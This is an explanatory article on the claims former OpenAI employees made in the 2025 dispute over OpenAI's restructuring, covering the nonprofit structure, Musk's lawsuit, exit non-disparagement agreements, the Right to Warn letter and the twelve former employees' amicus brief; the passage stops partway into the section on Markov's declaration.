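# Collective Claims by Former OpenAI Staff in the 2025 Restructuring Dispute

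## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the plan to change it

OpenAI is the California company behind ChatGPT. Its founders set it up as a charity in 2015, and from 2019 the charity's board controlled the business that built and sold its AI systems. In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan that would have ended this control. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, was already suing to stop any such change, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California had begun to ask questions. Former employees joined the dispute in the spring of 2025. Twelve offered the court a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and ten signed an open letter to the two attorneys general. In June, two watchdog groups collected earlier staff accounts in The OpenAI Files. Many of the staff claims concerned OpenAI's promises about how it would govern itself and who could enforce those promises.

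### A charity that controlled a business

The founders, including Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind. They incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware as a nonprofit. In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) in Musk's case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted founding papers under which the corporation existed "exclusively" for charitable or educational purposes and was "not organized for the private gain of any person". OpenAI (2024) recalled that its early aim was research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and cloud companies added computing credits and discounts worth at least another $100 million.

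OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says that GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. By 2019 OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

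OpenAI responded by creating a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to an agreed multiple of their stake, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors the multiple was 100. That round raised a little over $100 million, so those investors as a group could receive about $10 billion before any excess from their shares went to the nonprofit. The cap would therefore limit returns only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. It was meant for that case, because OpenAI expected AGI to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than OpenAI would owe its backers.

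The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the subsidiary's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

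Both sides can quote OpenAI's 2019 announcement on how permanent the structure was meant to be. OpenAI wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and in the next sentence that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" however the world evolved. The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), addressed to the two attorneys general by opponents of the restructuring, quoted the second sentence but replaced the first with an ellipsis. Together, the two sentences read as a firm promise about the mission and a softer one about the legal structure. The 2025 dispute was largely about whether nonprofit control was part of the mission or part of that structure.

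### The Charter and the duties behind it

In its 2018 Charter, which is about a page long, OpenAI commits itself to spreading the benefits of AGI broadly, to safety research, to staying at the technical frontier and to cooperating with other institutions. The most relevant parts here are the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and the stop-and-assist commitment, under which OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

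This is an unusual promise for a company, and a loose one. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and named nobody to judge whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it is. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the statement of principles the company issued that April does not mention stepping aside for anyone.

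A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. The nonprofit's directors owed theirs to the charitable purpose, and so to its beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", and because humanity cannot appear in court, Delaware law makes the state's attorney general its representative. Investors' interests came last. According to OpenAI's lawyers, the company warned investors that it had no obligation to make a profit and might never make one. Altman told Congress in May 2023, in testimony that Not for Private Gain quoted at length, that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." He presented nonprofit control, the profit caps and a majority-independent board as safeguards that kept the company on its mission.

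### What OpenAI proposed in December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced that it planned to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit, which here would be OpenAI's mission. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the subsidiary for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers.

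OpenAI's announcement implied, but did not state, that the nonprofit would lose control. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff "to pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI called the result "one of the best resourced non-profits in history", and it may well have been right about the money, but opponents objected to the loss of control. Not for Private Gain argued that under a PBC nobody could sue on behalf of the public, and only shareholders could go to court over how the directors balanced profit and public benefit. The nonprofit would have been a shareholder, but not a controlling one. The fate of the profit caps was also unclear; Fortune (2024) expected any limit on investor returns to change.

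OpenAI gave mostly financial reasons for the change. Major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI said it once again needed more capital than it had imagined. It said investors wanted to back it but, at that scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Altman had described that same feature to Congress as a safeguard.

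OpenAI was under pressure from investors to change its structure. Its lawyers told California in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the structure, and that the money it did secure was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The lawyers were arguing OpenAI's case, but press reports also describe funding that depended on a change. The journalist Lovely reported in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that investors in a $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not converted within two years. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman* (2025) reported SoftBank's statement that it would fund OpenAI with $10 billion in April 2025 and $30 billion in December, contingent on a transition to a for-profit by the end of the year.

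The need for capital looks real, but the same letter of May 2025 casts doubt on whether it required the end of nonprofit control proposed in the December plan. By May, OpenAI had changed course and said the nonprofit would stay in charge, yet its lawyers still promised investors "a recognizable capital structure". If ordinary shares are compatible with nonprofit control, the need for them was not a sufficient reason to give up that control.

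### Why two attorneys general could stop it

In the United States, state attorneys general oversee charities because charities have no owners to do so. Delaware had authority over OpenAI because the company is incorporated there, and California because OpenAI operates and holds its charitable assets there. On 6 December 2024 a California deputy attorney general wrote to the company that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to The Markup's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). The deputy also asked what the assets were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened her own review in October, and later hired outside counsel and a financial adviser to examine the transaction.

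It is probably more exact to say that either attorney general could sue to block the plan than that it needed their "approval", as news reports often put it. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* was probably right to treat each as holding a veto in practice. California's authority was open to some argument. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* maintained that the state may protect the assets of a charity incorporated elsewhere if the charity built them up in California. OpenAI's lawyers noted questions about the California office's authority and about which state's law applied, but chose not to press them while talks were going well. They denied any breach of trust, writing that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its stake in the subsidiary, which it had received in 2019 at an independently assessed fair value and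 had never diverted.

Musk's position was much weaker. A private plaintiff needs standing, a legally recognised personal stake in the dispute, and Musk was no longer an officer or member of OpenAI. He also owned a competitor, xAI, and in February 2025 he led a consortium that offered $97.375 billion for OpenAI's assets. When he asked California to join his suit, the attorney general's office refused. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office said Musk had not shown that joining would serve the public and that he seemed to want the charity's assets for his own purposes. His lawyer replied that Musk had no wish to buy OpenAI if the nonprofit structure stayed as it was. California continued its own review.

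### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Musk sued in August 2024. By November his complaint contained 26 claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others. He mainly alleged that Altman and Brockman had obtained more than $44 million in donations from him by promising that OpenAI would be a charity, and had then built a for-profit business. OpenAI and Altman denied this and accused him of trying to slow down a rival.

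On 29 November he asked for a preliminary injunction, an order freezing matters until trial. A plaintiff seeking one must ordinarily show a likelihood of winning, irreparable harm without the order, a balance of hardship in his favour, and a benefit to the public interest. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four of his requests on 4 March 2025. Gonzalez Rogers found almost no admissible evidence that OpenAI had barred its investors from funding competitors. The requests about directors shared with Microsoft and about self-dealing failed because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

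The remaining request, to halt the conversion, came much closer to succeeding. It depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use them for the purpose he gave them for. There was no contract or gift agreement, only emails. In September 2017 Musk had threatened to stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to stay a nonprofit, and Altman had answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had once considered turning it into a for-profit himself. The judge called Musk's chances "a toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction.

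Although she did not have to, the judge also wrote that if there was a trust, stopping a breach would serve the public interest and the balance of hardship would tip towards the plaintiffs. She agreed that spending the public's money on a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit does "significant and irreparable harm", but added that Musk's own bid for the company undermined his claim of such harm. She offered an expedited trial on the trust question alone. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

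Some commentary made the ruling sound worse for OpenAI than it was. The judge accepted Musk's standing for the purposes of the motion, in a footnote, and still called the existence of a trust a toss-up. Lovely treated the toss-up as a doubt about Musk's standing, and quoted an unnamed former OpenAI employee who put Musk's chance of winning on the merits, if he had standing, at "definitely over 75%". The order gives little support for that figure.

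The trial was postponed to the spring of 2026. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), four claims against the OpenAI defendants remained: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. The most important evidence for the charitable trust claim was what the founders had told Musk between 2015 and 2017. Former employees could testify instead to what OpenAI had told its staff.

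### Timeline, September 2024 to May 2026

- September 2024: News breaks that Altman plans to end the nonprofit board's control, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts.
- 9 October 2024: Delaware's attorney general opens her review.
- 29 November 2024: Musk asks for a preliminary injunction.
- 6 December 2024: California's attorney general's office questions OpenAI about its assets.
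- 27 December 2024: OpenAI publishes its plan for a PBC.
- 10 February 2025: Musk's consortium bids for OpenAI's assets.
- 4 March 2025: Gonzalez Rogers refuses the injunction.
- April 2025: Twelve former employees ask to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit.
- 14 April 2025: California declines to join the lawsuit.
- 17 April 2025: Not for Private Gain (2025) addresses its open letter, with ten former employees among the signatories, to both attorneys general.
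- 5 May 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control.
- June 2025: Two watchdog groups publish The OpenAI Files.
- 28 October 2025: Delaware states that it does not object to the revised plan, and OpenAI announces its new structure.
- 6 April 2026: OpenAI asks both attorneys general to investigate Musk's conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).
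- 26 April 2026: OpenAI issues new principles without the stop-and-assist commitment.
- May 2026: The trial of Musk's claims ends in a verdict.

### Collective and individual statements

A collective statement is a document in which several people make the same claims under their names, such as the twelve former employees' brief, or in which others compile several people's claims, such as The OpenAI Files. An individual departure statement is a post, interview or letter in which one person explains why they left or what they saw.

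## The exit agreements that restricted what former staff could say

For years before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. It warned them that they could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, if they refused. In 2025, Todor Markov, one of the twelve former employees who offered the court a brief, described this practice in a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. The April letter to the attorneys general and The OpenAI Files also raise the complaint.

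That repetition adds little evidence by itself. Nolan (2025) explained in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that the Files draw on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, and that much of the material was already public. For this complaint, it hardly matters whether the sources repeated one another, because journalists obtained the contracts.

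### What OpenAI asked people to sign

Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and at OpenAI it could be worth millions of dollars. Because OpenAI is a private company, its employees cannot sell their stakes on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell. In one such deal, in February 2024, buyers valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

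The documents governing this equity required a departing employee to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the vested units. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims, so someone who read the documents on joining might have seen little to worry about. The contract given to departing employees was much longer. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, reported that it also contained arbitration, non-solicitation, confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. In return, the employee received only the right to keep equity already earned.

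*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a late May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses of the exit agreement. The employee agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The employee also agreed to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", and accepted liability for all damages that a breach might cause OpenAI. Because of the confidentiality clause, people who signed could not explain their silence.

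Some people had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI's representative repeated the seven-day deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

One former employee declined to sign the exit agreement and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead wrote that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would have kept his stake but had no obvious way to turn it into money.

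People disagreed about how much speech the contract prohibited. The LessWrong post originally described it as forbidding almost anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, argued that the clause on "interference" was only meant to stop people stealing OpenAI's business relationships, and the post now includes a note that he may be right. In the comments, a former employee who had signed the agreement said they had assumed the ban could not possibly cover true and reasonable criticism, and had since received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. But an employee with a week to decide and no lawyer had to rely mainly on the wording.

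### How the terms became public

OpenAI offered the agreement to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in its governance division, and he did not sign it. On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that the exit papers barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed.

Altman replied the next day in a post on X, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that earlier exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", called himself "genuinely embarrassed", and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

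On 22 May, Vox published a second report, this time with the documents. Gizmodo summarised them as showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Business Insider picked out the one with Altman's name on it, dated 10 April 2023. Vox's report identified these signatures:

| Document | Main terms | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Letter sent to departing staff | Sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer; Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
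| Exit agreement | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy, in exchange for vested equity | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Incorporation papers of the company that handles staff equity | Vested units lapse without a release; OpenAI may cut a dismissed employee's units to zero and decides who may sell | Sam Altman, chief executive |

### Who knew, and when

The documents show that the terms existed, that OpenAI used them to pressure people who were leaving, and that its most senior executives had signed the papers. They are also consistent with Altman's statement that OpenAI never took away anyone's equity, since Vox reported threats but no cancellations.

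His statement that he did not know is harder to assess, partly because it is unclear what "this" referred to. His signature on the 2023 papers is strong evidence against him if he meant that he did not know the provision existed, but much weaker evidence if he meant that he did not know how OpenAI's staff were using it on people who left. Chief executives do sign long corporate papers without reading every clause, but this clause was not routine. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and one would expect whoever drafted such a clause to point it out to the client. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon apologised for the distress and said the company was working to fix the problem.

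In a message to staff that Vox obtained, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, said his team had caught it about a month earlier, and took the blame for the delay. But one set of exit papers that Vox published was signed by Lightcap and dated 29 April 2024, probably after Kwon's team had noticed the problem. This suggests that OpenAI kept using the provision after finding it, though it isn't evidence of what Altman knew.

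Bloomberg reported that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May. In his declaration, Markov says Altman denied at an all-hands meeting that he had known of the clause, and Futurism quotes Markov's conclusion that Altman "had directly lied to employees". A witness can testify to what Altman told the staff, but Markov inferred that it was a lie, and the signature alone does not prove that.

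### What OpenAI withdrew

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also said that it would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. A spokesperson said OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The spokesperson added, "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

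The release did not cover former employees whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" of past employees had been released.

Former employees compared their release emails in the comments under the LessWrong post and found that the wording differed. Some emails stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention that could change. One email released its recipient from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms "but nothing else", in the recipient's words, so the secrecy clause apparently still applied. The recipient, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce the release but realised that doing so would reveal the agreement. The human resources department gave permission when asked, but the recipient suspected that others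 might be keeping quiet for the same reason. Another commenter pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, and wondered what legal force an informal email had.

Tender offers also remained a worry. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it expected no change. This did not fully address the concern about people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company.

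### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous, including all those who still worked there. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

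The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments about them. They wrote that until governments supervise the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and that broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from doing so. They considered whistleblower laws inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

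They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
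- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first demand covers roughly what OpenAI had just withdrawn, but the signatories wanted a lasting commitment from every company. The fourth is the most far-reaching because it would protect some leaks, though the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

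Casey Newton was unimpressed by how little the signatories disclosed. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), he noted that Kokotajlo had told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI, but that the article contained only one specific complaint from him, that Microsoft, as "some employees believed", had put a new GPT-4 version into Bing before testing it properly. The company denied this. Newton also complained that such open letters had "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like in practice.

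The main answer to the first complaint came from Newton himself, who suggested that the employees' agreements may have prevented them from saying more. This is plausible, but ordinary confidentiality duties are probably a better explanation than the exit agreements. By June, OpenAI had told most former employees that it would not enforce their non-disparagement terms. The confidentiality duties still applied, and they cover the kind of internal detail that Newton wanted. One former employee had made a similar point under the LessWrong post. If critics cannot use anything they saw inside the company, a non-disparagement clause affects only criticism drawn from public information.

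Confidentiality is a much weaker answer to Newton's second complaint, because nobody needs to reveal a company secret to describe what careful development would involve. Leopold Aschenbrenner had been on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He published 165 pages on the path to superintelligence and its dangers on the same day as the letter, and Newton preferred them to the letter.

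OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Times* that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". OpenAI also created a hotline for staff to raise concerns anonymously. This partly met the second demand, but the signatories had wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In a letter of 1 July to Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers referred to a formal complaint already before the agency. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers from speaking out about AI risks.

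This charge was more serious than the one in May. Vox had reported pressure on people not to criticise OpenAI in public, while the whistleblowers accused the company of discouraging staff from going to the government, which SEC rules forbid. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), called the contracts illegal. The clauses quoted on LessWrong are less conclusive. They do not mention regulators, but they ban disparaging statements to "any third party", which a cautious employee might have taken to include regulators.

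Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August, writing that he was concerned the agreements "may be stifling" protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and asked for copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had let them. Without those answers, the charge that the contracts kept information from the government in practice remained an allegation.

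### What silence from former staff is worth

The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being released from them. The estimate is rough because it relies on an incomplete list of former staff and assumes that most of them signed, but it gives an idea of how many people might have had something to say and kept quiet.

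A made-up example shows how such restrictions weaken silence as evidence. Suppose that half of the former employees with serious concerns would speak up if they were free to, and that those without concerns would say nothing. A contented person is then twice as likely to stay silent as a worried one. This figure of two is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Now suppose that a contract and a threat to their equity cut the share of worried people who speak from one half to one in twenty. Then 95% of worried people stay silent, compared with 100% of contented people, and the ratio falls to about 1.05, so a person's silence is almost no evidence of what they think of OpenAI.

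The real effect may have been smaller. One former employee wrote under the post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, though wanting a reputation for keeping agreements probably had. The same person gave more weight to confidentiality, to the informal ways AI companies can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and to many researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. Another commenter thought people working in AI policy or safety evaluation would usually avoid attacking individual companies anyway.

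By the time former employees went to court and to the attorneys general in 2025, OpenAI had released most of its former staff from the non-disparagement terms almost a year before. Silence in 2025 was therefore somewhat more informative than silence in 2023, but former employees still had confidentiality duties and faced informal pressures. The silence of the hundreds who signed nothing doesn't show whether they agreed with those who did. Better evidence of support for OpenAI's leadership comes from people who took a position. In November 2023, the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless the board brought Altman back. But they also had a financial motive, as Platformer pointed out, because their equity stood to be worth millions if OpenAI carried on as a more conventional startup.

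## The brief by twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for permission to file an amicus brief supporting Musk's case. People who are not parties to a lawsuit write such briefs to help the court. The twelve argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had to keep control of the business. One of them, Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration accusing Altman of lying to employees. The judge denied the request on 1 May without ruling on whether any of the claims were true.

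### Who signed

NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* lists the signatories as Markov, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Richard Ngo, Neil Chowdhury and Jeffrey Wu. They told the court that between them they had worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024. They claimed "a significant interest" in the case because it concerned a mission and structure they had helped shape.

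Most of the eleven besides Markov had worked in AI safety, alignment (trying to make AI systems do what their developers intend) or policy, as Goldman reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). These are the employees most likely to have asked about safety and governance before they joined, so they are well placed to remember what OpenAI told people like them, but less able to speak for the engineers and sales staff, who may have joined for other reasons.

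Several of the twelve were already known as critics. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) reported that Kokotajlo and Saunders had accused OpenAI of racing recklessly for dominance in AI. Krueger had called for more accountability and transparency, and Wainwright had warned against trusting OpenAI's promises to do the right thing later. A signature from a known critic is less surprising, and so less informative, than one from somebody who had defended the company until then, though this doesn't make the critics wrong.

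Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, filed the request for the group. Fortune reported that he also signed the open letter to the attorneys general later that month. Eugene Volokh disclosed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) that he was local counsel, a lawyer who helps an outside colleague with a case in a particular court.

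OpenAI had countersued Musk the same week the brief was filed, claiming that he had "tried every tool available to harm" the company and asking for punitive damages. Headlines about former staff backing Musk were accurate about their position in the lawsuit but slightly misleading about their motives. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quoted a post on X in which Markov wrote that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest".

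### The argument

The twelve former employees began their argument with what OpenAI had promised and ended with what they expected to happen if it broke those promises. The steps in their argument have quite different kinds of support.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's mission and strategy | Document, with an inference about what "central" implies |
| OpenAI used its structure to recruit staff | Observation by the people it recruited |
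| Altman reaffirmed the importance of nonprofit control at a staff meeting in late 2020 | Observation, but only for those who were there |
| Giving up that control would violate the mission | Inference |
| OpenAI could no longer credibly make the stop-and-assist commitment | Inference from the Charter and the planned structure |
| Shareholders would push OpenAI to race and perhaps cut corners on safety | Prediction |

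The documents support the first step well. The signatories could point to Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, in which he presented nonprofit control as a safeguard. The advocacy group Encode, which had filed its own brief four months earlier, found a more striking example on OpenAI's website. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) quotes an October 2022 text message in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". This message makes it hard to conclude that he considered the board's power a formality.

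That is weaker support for the claim that a nonprofit which gave up its controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission". OpenAI's leaders could have valued the arrangement highly in 2022 without having promised to keep it forever, and in 2019 the company had reserved the right to update its structure. The Charter does not commit OpenAI to staying under a nonprofit. The signatories therefore had to argue that the Charter's commitments were worth little without nonprofit control, and their main example was the stop-and-assist commitment.

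### What OpenAI told recruits

According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), the signatories wrote that executives had repeatedly stressed the importance of OpenAI's structure and that many employees joined because the nonprofit's mission inspired them. Some had reportedly turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI honest.

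The rejected offers are better evidence than the general statement because these people gave something up for their belief. A letter from Google can also confirm that an offer existed. The comparison with Anthropic makes sense too, because Anthropic is a PBC. A candidate who cared about nonprofit control would have had a reason to prefer OpenAI, even though both companies talked about safety.

Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI and was not among the twelve, gave them some support. He said of the restructuring plan, "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI." Miles Brundage, who used to lead AI policy at the company, warned that the nonprofit was gradually losing control.

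Lessig wrote in the brief that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had relied on OpenAI's commitments. This follows fairly directly from the recruitment claim as a moral complaint, but it was less useful as a legal argument because no employee was suing over a broken promise. The plaintiffs were Musk, his company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former member of OpenAI's board.

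The signatories' experience also doesn't establish whether anyone meant to mislead them. A recruiter who used nonprofit control as a sales pitch in 2021 might have told a candidate the same thing as one who believed the nonprofit would stay in charge.

### The meeting in late 2020

According to Firstpost, the signatories wrote that Altman, at an all-staff meeting around the end of 2020, described the nonprofit's governance and oversight as critical to putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term financial gain. This is the brief's most specific claim about OpenAI's leaders.

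Only people who worked at OpenAI at the time of the meeting can confirm first-hand what Altman said. Hilton, Krueger and Sastry worked there then, and Adler probably did. Campbell joined in 2021 and Kokotajlo in 2022, so they must have learned of the meeting from a colleague or a document. Reports of the filing give no individual dates for the other six. If everyone employed at the time attended, between three and ten of the twelve would have heard Altman speak.

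Not all twelve signers witnessed what this claim describes, and those who did were not independent of one another. If three of them had separately written down the same recollection more than four years later, that would be strong evidence. But in approving a shared draft, each might have deferred to the colleague with the clearest memory or to whoever had kept notes. A recording or slides would settle the matter far better than more signatures.

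Still, the claim is easy to believe. The signatories' account of what Altman told staff in 2020 closely matches his 2022 text message and his 2023 Senate testimony. A fabricated or badly distorted memory would be less likely to match them so well, though the signatories knew of the Senate testimony when they filed the brief. The meeting matters mainly because it shows that Altman gave the same assurance to employees who were deciding whether to stay.

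### Stop-and-assist and the prediction about safety

The signatories called the stop-and-assist commitment "merge and assist". They argued that OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to helping a rival close to AGI once the nonprofit becomes an ordinary shareholder. They said its new controlling shareholders would gain if it instead chose to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". According to Firstpost, they also warned that the power of advanced AI could become concentrated among those shareholders.

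This argument required no inside knowledge. Encode had made it in December 2024, using the text of the Charter and Delaware's statute on PBCs. Because both briefs rely on the same texts for this step, the former employees' agreement with Encode adds little beyond showing that people who knew the company found the argument convincing.

The argument is good, although Encode overstated it by asking how a for-profit company "required to seek a return for investors" could legally stop competing with another company in its industry. A PBC's directors must also weigh its public benefit, so they could choose to honour the commitment. But as Encode pointed out, they would owe the public no duty to do so. The twelve asked whether anyone could rely on the commitment, which is a better question than whether keeping it would be legal.

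OpenAI's critics can also overstate how reliable the commitment was before. The Charter left open who would decide when a rival qualified, and OpenAI's investors already stood to lose money if it stopped competing, though they had accepted that risk. But under nonprofit control, the board could order the company to stop without owing investors a profit, and attorneys general could go to court if the directors neglected the mission.

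The prediction about cutting corners also depends on the assumption that nonprofit control was restraining OpenAI at the time. The signatories' own statements cast some doubt on this. Kokotajlo and Saunders had complained about a reckless race while the nonprofit was fully in charge, and Markov swore that the Charter provided "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. If OpenAI was already racing, it is not obvious how much worse things would get without nonprofit control.

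The best reply is probably that a power can be worth keeping even if its holders rarely use it. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but gave way within days after almost the entire staff threatened to leave. The nonprofit could remove the chief executive, which an ordinary minority shareholder cannot do, but it could not keep him out. On this evidence, the December plan would have eliminated a real but weak safeguard, and the signatories' prediction would be more convincing as a claim that the risk would rise than as a forecast of what OpenAI would do.

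### Markov's declaration

A declaration carries more weight than a brief because its author can be prosecuted for a false statement of fact. Markov's is the only declaration that press reports of the filing describe. A former OpenAI researcher, he was working at Anthropic by April 2025.

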